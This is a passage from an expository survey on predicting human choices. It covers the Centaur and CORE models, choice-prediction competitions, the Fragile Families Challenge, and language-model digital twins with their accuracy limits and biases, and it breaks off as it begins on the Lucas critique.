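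In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network on people's choices in about 13,000 gambling problems. Oh and Gobet report that the network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed, and that it learned the S-shaped curve on its own. According to *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*, the new theory the team drew from the data mixes earlier ones in a way that depends on the gamble, for example on how much its outcomes vary.

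A network like this predicts only choices between gambles. It cannot take a memory test or a game with other players as input.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover many kinds of experiment with a single model, Centaur. They started with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion adjustable weights. Their data came from Psych-101, which contains 10.7 million choices made by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, and which Oh and Gobet later used too. They wrote out each person's session as text, with the instructions, what the person saw, each choice and its result, then trained the model further, or fine-tuned it, to predict the choices. Fine-tuning did not change Llama's original weights; it adjusted a small set of added ones, called an adapter, equal to 0.15% of the total.

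The team held back a tenth of the participants for testing and compared Centaur with 14 psychological and statistical models, each designed for particular kinds of experiment. Centaur did better in all but one experiment. They also tested it on experiments not included in Psych-101. The scores below are average log losses, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Psychological model |
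|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar planning task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A log loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made (e^−0.44 ≈ 0.64), while the psychological models gave it 57%. So Centaur's advantage on familiar experiments is clear but moderate.

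The new tasks vary in how much they differ from those in Psych-101. In the planning task, players choose one of two spaceships and look for treasure on the planet where it lands. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other one. Suppose a ship lands on the planet it rarely visits and the player finds treasure there. Someone who repeats whatever worked last time will take the same ship again, but someone who plans will take the other ship, because it usually goes to that planet. Psych-101 contained the spaceship version, and the test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets but kept the structure of the task.

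The change to three options was also small, since Psych-101 included similar games with two options and with more than three. The psychological model did badly here, scoring close to the 1.10 (ln 3) that results from giving all three options equal probability. But the researchers had taken its settings from a two-option experiment, and a psychologist using the model would normally adjust them to the new game. The logic questions, based on the US law school admission test, are the most impressive of the three tests because Psych-101 contained no logical reasoning. Centaur also did well on six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

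In an earlier study, participants guessed the moves of either humans or an artificial agent in economic games, and predicted the humans more accurately. Given the same task, Centaur was also more accurate with humans, guessing right 64% of the time for humans and 35% for the artificial agent.

### Why assistants predict people less well

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) gathered a larger collection, Psych-201, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. Centaur again did better than Llama on tasks it was not trained on, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

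They used the collection mainly to compare "base" language models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions that companies have trained further to be assistants. The base models predicted people better in almost every comparison. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap widened from 0.02 standard deviations in an older generation to 0.16 in a recent one, while the base models kept improving.

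The gap was among the largest in experiments on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's biases and rules of thumb from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. If they are right, this supports Stich's doubts about predicting people by asking what an ideally rational agent would do, because learning to find the right answer makes a model worse at predicting what people will answer.

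### Behaviour without cognition

Several cognitive scientists objected to calling Centaur a model of cognition. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) describe it as a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition", because it includes no mechanism for how people remember, learn or decide. They contrast it with Soar and ACT-R, two computer models of the whole mind that researchers have developed over decades. Both rule out some patterns, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. Orr and colleagues think Centaur could learn this pattern, or almost any other regular one, if it were in the training records.

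They also note that Centaur has about 7,000 weights for every choice it was fine-tuned on, but this overstates the problem because fine-tuning adjusted only the adapter, which has about ten weights per choice. Most of the other information in Centaur comes from the text on which Meta trained Llama.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, warn against the "ascription fallacy", the mistake of concluding that a machine produces its answers in a human-like way because the answers are human-like. In the planning task, they found that other language models could fit people's choices about as well as Centaur. These models had no special training on the task and were given only information about its structure.

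Most of this criticism is about explanation. A forecaster can use Centaur's predictions without believing that it works like a mind, and Binz and his co-authors describe turning it into a theory as the next step. But a theory that rules out some behavior would also help forecasters, because they could use it to predict what people won't do in situations for which there are no records.

*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) raises a problem that affects prediction more directly. Psychologists design experiments around a few critical comparisons, and a model can fit the results well overall while getting those comparisons wrong. The same thing happened with Anna's 50 Saturdays, where the one closure she had heard about hardly affected the average score.

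### Whether the models use the task

Another criticism is that Centaur may largely ignore the task and just continue the pattern of each person's earlier choices. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur could beat the psychological models even when the text described no task. In other experiments, Centaur did worse than those models when the researchers removed the earlier choices.

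Anna's 45 visits in 50 Saturdays are also a history of choices, and any sensible forecaster would take them into account. But a predictor that used only that history would give the same forecast in all three versions of her story.

Liu and Ding tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best (*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, 2025). In one, people learn which trees grow well in two gardens by choosing whether to plant trees of varying leafiness and branchiness. When Liu and Ding deleted everything except the choices, Centaur still beat the psychological models on two of the four tasks. It beat them on all four when they removed only the instructions, and also when they gave it a false instruction to always answer "J". They conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions, though they note that it did best with the original text.

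The false instruction is a weaker test than it looks, because the people in the records never received it and their choices plainly don't follow it. Someone who has watched a person ignore an order for 50 rounds should expect that person to keep ignoring it. Deleting the true instructions also leaves the trees, the choices and the points in the text, which reveal a good deal about the task.

Oh and Gobet tried to find out which parts of the text matter, using eight fine-tuned models of their own and 27 experiments. They removed information in stages and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing was left:

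retention = (ln *k* − log loss with the reduced text) / (ln *k* − log loss with the full text)

Here *k* is the number of options, and ln *k* is the score for giving each option equal probability. Retention is 1 if the model loses nothing and 0 if it does no better than guessing.

| What the model could read | Retention |
|---|---|
| The full text | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
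| Sentences with placeholders such as "a shape" and "some points" | −0.12 |
| A list of possible responses and the past choices | −0.26 |

Masking what participants saw and what results they got accounted for 75.7% of the total loss. Removing the instructions accounted for 12.5%, and removing the sentences around the choices for 11.7%. The models therefore relied heavily on the content of the task. Xie and Zhu had recovered accuracy from past choices alone. Oh and Gobet found that this result held in two tasks where each choice depends on earlier ones, but not on average.

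A predictor with no information can score zero by giving every option the same probability, so the negative scores mean that the reduced text misled the models, probably because their training data contained nothing like it. The test shows what these models rely on, but it doesn't show how well a model could predict new choices if it were trained to use only past ones.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects. The sets of objects were independent of each other, so their order shouldn't matter, and shuffling hardly changed the models' predictions. In another, people chose between a smaller amount of money now and a larger one later. Shuffling changed the predictions in this experiment, as it should, because each offer depended on the person's previous answer.

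*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur in a field far from its training. It used Centaur to predict how people in nine earlier studies had answered questions about computer code, such as what a program would output or how readable it was. Centaur's predictions were closer to people's answers than Llama's were. Centaur also gained more than Llama from information about the task and depended less on earlier responses. One would expect the opposite if fine-tuning had mainly taught Centaur a shortcut.

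### Familiar and unfamiliar experiments

A model needs far fewer than 70 billion weights to predict new people's choices in familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet matched their own reproduction of Centaur with a model of 0.6 billion weights by giving it a larger adapter. Fine-tuning improved their eight main models by an average of 0.188 nats, while using the largest model in a family instead of the smallest added about 0.02 nats.

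More data of the same kind wouldn't help much either. As Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the number of participants, the improvement in their largest model shrank each time, from 0.016 nats for the first doubling to 0.008 for the fourth. They think adding new kinds of experiment would probably help more, but they didn't test this.

Model size matters much more in unfamiliar experiments, where scores vary widely. Among fine-tuned models, a tenfold increase in size improved the score by 0.10 to 0.17 nats, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 in familiar experiments. All 14 fine-tuned models beat the best base model in familiar experiments, but only three did in unfamiliar ones. This suggests that in a new situation, the broad knowledge of the world that larger models acquire from text can help more than training on millions of choices from other experiments. It doesn't show that fine-tuning is useless,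 because the best base model had 14 billion weights and was as large as any of the fine-tuned ones.

Learning from behaviour alone has a significant limit, since the models that predict best in new tasks also rely on what they learned from human writing.

### CORE

Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, removed this source of knowledge by training their model, CORE, only on records of psychological experiments. CORE has 452,608 adjustable weights, less than a hundred-thousandth as many as Centaur. They built it from established ideas about memory, namely that people link things that occur together, learn from errors in their predictions, and forget.

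CORE reads the text of a session as a series of speech sounds, each of which it represents as a list of numbers, *x*. Its memory is a table of numbers, *H*, which starts empty in every session. At each step *t*, the model does the following:

1. It computes from the current input a key *k*, which works like a label for storing and finding information, as well as forgetting factors *α* and learning rates *β*, all of which lie between 0 and 1.
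2. It fades the old memory by multiplying it by *α*.
3. It uses the key to look up what the faded memory predicts, and subtracts this from the actual input to get the prediction error *v*.
4. It adds the error to the memory under that key, in proportion to *β*.
5. It reads the memory with a query, another label computed from the input, and passes the result on.

As equations, with diag(·) meaning that each feature has its own factor, steps 2 to 4 are

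*vₜ* = *xₜ* − *Hₜ₋₁* diag(*αₜ*) *kₜ*

*Hₜ* = *Hₜ₋₁* diag(*αₜ*) + diag(*βₜ*) *vₜ kₜ*ᵀ

The product *vₜ kₜ*ᵀ multiplies every number in the error by every number in the key, which ties the two together in the table.

Suppose the key is 1 and the memory is a single number, 0.60, which estimates how often a slot machine pays. Let *α* be 0.9 and *β* be 0.5. Forgetting first reduces the estimate to 0.9 × 0.60, or 0.54. If the machine then pays, so that *x* is 1, the error is 0.46 and the new estimate is 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.46, or 0.77. If it doesn't pay, the new estimate is 0.27. Without forgetting, the update is *H* + *β*(*x* − *H*), the form of learning rule that psychologists have used since the early 1970s to describe how animals learn to expect food after a signal.

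CORE has six layers of such memories, each processing the output of the layer below. The last layer's output determines the probability that the participant will press each available button.

Binz and Schulz trained CORE on about 7 million choices from 137 experiments in Psych-201 and tested it on 597,873 choices from other sessions of the same studies. Its total log loss was 262,572 (0.44 per choice), compared with 389,151 (0.65 per choice) for Centaur. This means CORE typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice the participant made, and Centaur 52%. CORE did better in 47 of the 62 studies.

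The comparison probably favours CORE. Centaur was trained on the smaller Psych-101, which probably lacked some of the studies, and an AI system had rewritten the transcripts in a different form. A fairer comparison is with a Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, which Binz and Schulz trained on the same data with similar settings. It scored 329,043, and CORE beat it in every study. So CORE is very good at predicting new sessions of experiments it was trained on, but this test doesn't measure how well it predicts unfamiliar ones.

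CORE also made choices in place of the participants, and these choices reproduced 50 of the 67 effects that the original studies had reported.

| Kind of experiment | Effects reproduced |
|---|---|
| Exploring unknown options | 11 of 11 |
| Learning from rewards | 10 of 11 |
| Risky choices and choices over time | 9 of 13 |
| Planning | 4 of 6 |
| Learning functions and categories | 9 of 14 |
| Language and social judgement | 7 of 12 |

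CORE did worst on language and social judgement. For example, it didn't detect ungrammatical sentences, and its choices didn't change the way people's do when a moral dilemma is reworded. Binz and Schulz think this is because people use knowledge they acquired outside the laboratory in these tasks. Some of the other failures may be less serious, since six of the missing effects were in the right direction but too weak to be statistically significant.

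### A win for theory or for a better learner

Binz and Schulz present CORE as evidence that a few principles from psychology explain much of human behaviour. To see how much each part contributed, they changed one at a time and retrained the model. The log loss rose by 98,916 with one layer instead of six, by 13,483 without forgetting, by 7,014 with the word fragments that language models normally use instead of speech sounds, and by 4,423 when the model stored the raw input instead of prediction errors.

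Layers made by far the biggest difference, and almost every modern neural network has them. Learning from prediction errors, the idea with the strongest roots in psychology, lowered the loss by less than 2%. Binz and Schulz acknowledge that CORE's memory also closely resembles recent designs from machine learning. These results suggest that much of CORE's success comes from learning sequences efficiently.

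Other results support the psychological reading. In games that start afresh several times, the learning rate in one part of the model fell during 15 of 17 experiments, as it should when a learner becomes more certain. One of the model's memories lasted longer as a game went on, then shortened by 80% when a new game began, which fits the theory that people divide their experience into separate events. But Binz and Schulz chose the parts of the model where these effects were strongest, though most other parts of the same layer changed in the same direction. They also say CORE's principles are interpretable but its computations are not, because nobody knows what the learned rules for computing keys and learning rates mean.

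At best, CORE supports theories of memory and learning, and it contains no concepts of belief or desire. It stands in for the participant, taking in the same text and outputting a button press, without reasoning about the participant's mind. This makes it more like mental simulation than like the belief-desire reasoning of inverse planning.

The experiments CORE predicts best are also ones where those concepts add little to a prediction. In a slot-machine game, everyone wants points, and what a player believes about the machines depends almost entirely on the results shown on the screen, so a running average of those results can stand in for the player's belief. No screen shows what Anna has heard about the café. To predict what she will do, CORE would have to infer from the story who had read which message. It would also need information about what people do when a café is closed, but its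 training data mentions cafés or repairs only if they came up in an experiment.

### Giving a learner some theory

Researchers can also combine the two approaches by giving a learning program a theory's predictions as part of its input. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes an open competition that tested this. Teams received people's choices in 210 gambling problems and had to predict the choices in 60 others, whose results the organisers published only after the deadline.

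The organisers supplied a theory called BEAST, which assumes that people value each gamble by adding a best estimate of its average value to the average of a few outcomes they imagine. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* gives its rule. A simulated person chooses gamble A over gamble B if

(best estimate of A − best estimate of B) + (average of imagined outcomes of A − average for B) + noise > 0

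BEAST applies this rule to 4,000 simulated people who differ in how many outcomes they imagine and how they imagine them. The rule helps explain why people sometimes ignore unlikely outcomes. If someone imagines five outcomes and each has a 5% chance of being a loss, there is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that none of them is a loss.

The winning team fed BEAST's forecast, along with measures of the separate tendencies it assumes, into a program that combines many small decision trees. Plonsky and colleagues scored each entry by how many people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the entry did. The winner scored 23.7. A version of BEAST without machine learning came second with 22.7, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The only one of the 20 entries that used no psychological theory came 16th, with 15.2.

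With only 210 problems to learn from, a good theory was more useful than a good learning program. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), the later published version of this work, reports that the winning model also beat neural networks on two large datasets and predicted well in experimental settings that were not in its training data. This counts against the idea that more data makes theory unnecessary, which Peterson's 13,000 problems had seemed to show.

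Human data can also be used to correct a theory. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) describes a network that first learned to imitate a theory of how people infer a rule from examples, and then learned from people's guesses. The network found the correct rule 69% of the time both before and after this second step, but afterward it was better at predicting what people would guess. It was also better on 11 rules that were not in the human data, apparently because it now gave more weight to simple rules, as people do.

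Researchers can use a model's predictions to improve a theory that people can read. In a study of how people choose between two products rated by four experts, Binz, Akata and colleagues asked a language model to describe the participants' strategy. According to its description, people count the positive ratings and follow the best expert only when there is a tie. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted but this strategy did not. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. A formula that blended the two considerations fitted the choices as well as Centaur did, scoring 71.7 against Centaur's 72.5 on a measure where lower is better. The researchers fitted the formula separately to each participant, so this isn't a test on new people, but it shows that a single task may require very little of a 70-billion-weight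 model.

Some theories help a machine-learning model more than others. On gambles where people received no feedback, BEAST alone scored 15.2 and the best version of prospect theory 7.2, although BEAST had learned from more of the competition's data. Adding machine learning improved both only slightly, to 16.8 and 7.6. Plonsky and colleagues think BEAST did better partly because it was designed to work even when people don't understand or believe the probabilities they read, whereas prospect theory assumes that they do. In a gambling experiment, the doubtful belief is always about a number the researchers wrote, so they can build it into the theory beforehand, but with Anna, someone first has to find out what she has heard.

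## How well particular people can be predicted

The models in those experiments had almost no information about each participant beyond the choices made in one session. Researchers have tested whether thousands of facts about a person's life make predictions much more accurate, using long-running records of families and, more recently, language models that answer as a particular person.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

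The Fragile Families study follows thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000. Its interviewers questioned mothers, fathers, teachers and eventually the children, visited homes and gave psychological tests. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 competition to predict what had happened to the children by age 15, held before outside researchers could see those outcomes.

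Teams received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the time from the child's birth to age 9. They also received six age-15 outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the others. The outcomes were the child's grades, the child's perseverance, material hardship, eviction, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether that caregiver had taken part in job training.

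The organisers scored each entry by how much it improved on the average of the training data:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always predicting the average)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average for every child scores 0. The best of 160 teams scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With a score of 0.2, the typical error is √0.8, or 89%, of the error from predicting the average. With a score of 0.05, it is 97%.

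The organisers compared these entries with a regression that used only four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the same outcome, or a similar one, measured at age 9. This regression did only slightly worse than the winners and beat many of the other entries.

The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. A forecast's accuracy depended mostly on the family. Every team did well on children with ordinary grades, did badly on those with unusually high or low ones, and missed most evictions.

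Researchers had published more than 750 articles using these data, so the low scores were awkward. Social scientists may understand children's lives less well than they thought. Or their findings may mostly concern differences between groups, which can be real and well measured even if they don't help much in predicting any one child's life.

### Why the forecasts missed

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the algorithms had missed. They deliberately chose many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best algorithm had predicted. The person leading each interview did not know how the child's grades compared with the prediction.

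Bella had a happy childhood and parents with stable jobs. After the last survey used for the predictions, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella struggled at school and eventually dropped out. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75, because during the term being measured he attended school online from the basement, where he played video games. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

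Other causes were already present by age 9. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning and her grandparents helped her enrol in a better one. The survey didn't record this support, and Lola's average was 3.75 instead of the predicted 3.04. Hennessey answered in the survey that she felt "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. Her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police, but the same answer from another child would probably not have meant this.

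Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error of a forecast into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variance in outcomes among people with identical records. Learning error is the squared difference between the forecast and the true average for those people. Suppose that children with Bella's record have an average grade of 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and an algorithm predicts 2.8 for all of them. The irreducible error is 0.6², or 0.36, and the learning error is 0.2², or 0.04. A perfect algorithm would only lower the total error from 0.40 to 0.36.

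Asking for "more data" is therefore ambiguous. Data on more families would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. More facts about each family would reduce the irreducible error but could increase the learning error, because fewer families would share any given record. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed only simple effects and pairwise combinations, an algorithm would have to estimate 500,500 weights from data on only 2,121 children. The interviews didn't reveal any short list of extra questions that would have helped much.

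Lundberg and colleagues expect most life outcomes to be hard to predict for these reasons. They make exceptions for outcomes that can be predicted well from their own past values and for forecasts over a very short time, such as a day. Both exceptions apply to a forecast of whether Anna will go to the café this morning.

### Language models that answer as someone

A language model might avoid some of the learning error, because it doesn't have to discover from 2,121 children how a parent's death affects schoolwork. The digital twins that Park and colleagues built from two-hour interviews are the usual starting point for this research. Their best-known result is a normalised accuracy of 85%:

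normalised accuracy = twin's accuracy / person's agreement with their own answers two weeks later

The 85% figure comes from the original 2024 version of the study, in which twins given only demographic facts scored about 70%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the figure doesn't mean the twins gave the same answer as the person 85% of the time.

Normalising can make weak predictors look good. Using the latest version's figures, the twin that combines the interview with survey answers scores 72.8 / 79.5, or 92%. Always choosing the sample's most common answer uses no information about the person and still scores 59.3 / 79.5, or 75%.

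Still, the personal data clearly helped on these survey questions. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, someone who says they are a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Much of the benefit came from a small amount of material. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the interview-only twins' accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%.

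The participants also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, but the personal data didn't help predict their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with the most personal data were wrong by 0.29 on average. Twins with only demographic facts were wrong by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21.

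### The "funhouse mirrors" study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, later published in *Science Advances*. They used an existing panel of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins built from this panel had earlier reached a normalised accuracy of 88%.

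Peng and colleagues invited the panel to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular news article or apply for a particular job. They gave the same questions to each person's twin, a language model (GPT-4.1) with all of that person's earlier answers in its prompt. To measure accuracy, they divided the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's.

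| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 or more answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Most of the improvement over random answers came from the model's general knowledge. Adding 500 answers raised accuracy by only 0.014, and the difference between the full twins and the demographic ones could easily be due to chance. The personal data helped more with correlation, but 0.197 is still low. (The correlation without personal data isn't zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

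An example from the study shows how correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, and full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the full twins show which person feels less in control.

Peng and colleagues also explain why other studies report much higher correlations. Park and colleagues calculated theirs across questions for each person, not across people for each question. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a twin that gave everyone the average profile would score well on Park's measure. Park's demographic twins had a correlation of 0.73 on personality traits, but their average error was the same as that from predicting the sample average for everyone.

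Peng and colleagues found five distortions in the twins' answers:

1. Insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a full twin's answer was 0.175 away from that of a model with no personal data, but 0.252 away from the person's own.
2. Stereotyping. Full twins were closer still to the demographic twins, at 0.132.
3. Representation bias. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
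4. Ideological bias. The twins gave more trusting answers about other people than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of algorithms in hiring.
5. Hyper-rationality. The twins knew too much and reasoned too well. On questions with correct answers, they tended to get everything right.

The twins' hyper-rationality had an exception. People tend to stay with the default option, and the twins showed this tendency strongly in a famous published experiment but not in a new one designed for the study. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the famous experiment, so a twin that shows a well-known bias may be reproducing published findings rather than predicting the person.

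### Results with newer models

Peng and colleagues tried newer language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with a setting that made its answers less random. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, did worse than GPT-4.1.

Park and colleagues have since tested for the same distortions using Claude Opus 5.5, with more encouraging results. Demographic twins again agreed more with a model that had no personal data (75% of answers) than with the person (61%). Twins with interviews and survey answers agreed more with the person (73%) than with the generic model (64%). They also agreed more with the person than with a demographic stereotype, and the accuracy gaps by education and income shrank. The twins were no less hyper-rational in the economic games. Some of the researchers now have a financial interest in Simile, a company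 that sells such simulations, although they collected the data before founding it.

The newer model can't fully explain the difference, since interviews already gave a large advantage in the 2024 version. The type of question probably matters more. Park's survey twins were given a person's answers to other questions from the same survey, and someone's view on one political issue is good evidence of their view on another. Peng's twins had to predict reactions to unfamiliar articles, job advertisements and other new material. The difference in questions would also explain why the interviews didn't improve predictions in the economic games.

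In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 behavioural studies with twins from the same panel that Peng and colleagues used. The twins could reproduce average effects but were of little use for identifying which people differed from the average. The researchers added a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other side sees them, because a person's party should matter there and make individual differences easier to predict. Newer models and richer personal data improved some scores, but not reliably enough to reduce the number of people a researcher would need to question.

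### Averages and individuals

A predictor can get an average right without knowing anything about the people in it. Suppose Anna's café has 100 regulars and sends a voucher to half of them. On Saturday, 40 of the 50 people with vouchers come, and so do 30 of the 50 without. A forecaster predicts both numbers exactly, but picks at random which people in each group will come.

| | Voucher | No voucher |
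|---|---|---|
| Regulars | 50 | 50 |
| Come on Saturday | 40 | 30 |
| Named by the forecaster as coming | 40 | 30 |
| Individuals forecast correctly, on average | 34 | 26 |

In the voucher group, about 32 of the 40 people named will come (80% of 40), and about 2 of the 10 others will stay away, which makes about 34 correct predictions. The same calculation gives about 26 (18 + 8) for the group without vouchers. The forecaster is exactly right that 70 people will come and that the voucher raises attendance by 20 percentage points, but predicts only about 60 of the 100 individuals correctly. Predicting that everyone will come would be correct for 70 of them.

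Wang and colleagues make the same point by imagining a set of twins' answers shuffled among the people they represent. Shuffling keeps the average the same but destroys all information about individuals. Conversely, twins whose answers are all too high by the same amount can still rank people correctly, and a small sample of real answers is enough to correct the average.

When a researcher estimates an average by combining real answers with twin answers, the correlation limits how many fewer people the survey needs. Even with unlimited twin answers, a correlation of *r* can reduce that number by at most a fraction *r*². With Peng's 0.197, that is about 4%, so a survey of 1,000 people would still need about 961. Halving the sample would require a correlation of about 0.71.

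Averages are also easier to predict because individual differences largely cancel out. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 1 around their group's true average, the average of 1,000 answers typically differs from that true average by about 0.03 (1/√1000).

### Forecasting the results of experiments

Language models have done much better at forecasting how a treatment changes the average response than at predicting what a particular person will do. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 American participants for *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 answer as people with various demographic profiles would, and compared its average answers between conditions. Across 476 effects, the predicted and actual sizes correlated at 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The correlation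 stayed high for experiments that were unpublished when the model's training data ended, so memory of published results can't explain it.

Later studies mostly agree that models can predict the direction of effects. *The AI interviewer* describes a study in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments, but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. It also cites a study reporting about 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments in economics. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated participants responded in the right direction in three experiments on foreign policy, including some where people decided in groups. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a specially built model got the direction of differences between groups right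 in 84% of cases, compared with 81% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 77% for a statistical model using demographics.

The size of an effect is harder to predict. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues included, demographic twins exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and the richest twins by 4.9. The richest twins' predictions still had a correlation of 0.92 with the real effects, because multiplying every prediction by the same factor doesn't change the correlation. With only five experiments, though, the true correlation could be as low as 0.2 by the usual formula. The exaggeration matters because the number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size. A researcher who relied on a forecast 4.9 times too large would recruit about a twenty-fourth of the people required.

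*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested how well models could forecast effect sizes directly from economists' research plans. The test covered 3,068 forecasts for 39 papers whose results came out after the models' training data ended. More capable models seemed to forecast better, although fewer results were available to test the newest ones.

Forecasts of what people do can be much worse than forecasts of what they say in surveys. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) reports that language models, including some trained on behavioural data, misjudged vaccination rates in real trials by up to 75 percentage points. Their predicted effects varied erratically in size and direction. Averaging over simulated participants can't correct such errors, because they all come from the same model and share its biases. Even in Peng's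 surveys, the twins' average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average, so asking ten real people would have been about as informative.

### Three causes of failure

A forecast of what one person will do can fail because the forecaster lacks data, the method uses the data badly, or nothing measured in advance determines what the person will do. These causes need different remedies, and researchers can partly separate them by changing one thing at a time.

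Much of the error in Park's survey results came from having too little data about each participant. A language model fine-tuned on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 62.2% accuracy with demographic facts and 75.2% with interviews and survey answers. With similarly rich data, changing the method made less difference. A program that combines decision trees scored 72.6% using only the survey answers and demographics, almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5, which also had the interviews.

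In a similar check, Peng and colleagues trained a decision-tree program on up to 650 people's answers to the question it had to predict, along with those people's 500 earlier answers. The correlation between its predictions and new people's answers stayed below 0.29. A better method might improve on the twins' 0.2, but the 500 answers seem to contain fairly little information about the new questions. The twins did as well on this measure as the program did after training on about 180 people's answers, even though their model had been given none of those answers.

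It is harder to say how much the method mattered in the Fragile Families Challenge. The agreement among 160 teams suggests that no standard technique would have done much better, but all the teams learned from the same 2,121 children, so they could have shared a large learning error. In the economic games, people's choices were fairly stable over two weeks, so something about each person could have improved the forecasts. It is unclear whether the interviews didn't capture it or the models didn't use it. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of what people do.

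The third cause is the hardest to establish. Bella's father died after the last survey, so no analysis of the earlier answers could have revealed his death. But *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that such errors should be called irreducible only relative to what researchers currently measure. A medical record might have shown that he was at risk, and nobody can rule out that some other measurement would have helped. Lundberg's own definition already allows for that possibility.

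For a forecaster, the timing of information often matters more than whether an event was unpredictable in principle. A teacher who heard about the death could have lowered the forecast for Bella's grades that week, long before the age-15 survey. A two-hour interview with Anna last month would not reveal whether her friend texted her last night.

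## What happens when circumstances change or people react

A text message changes what Anna does on one Saturday, but other events change her habits. If the café starts charging for seats, a predictor that continues the old pattern will be wrong every week until it has new data, unless it has some information about why the old pattern held. Economists noticed this problem early because governments wanted to know what would happen under policies they had never tried.

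### The Lucas critique

By the 1970s, governments were using large statistical models of the economy to compare policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) granted that these models made good short-term forecasts but argued that they could not, even in principle, predict the effects of a different policy.

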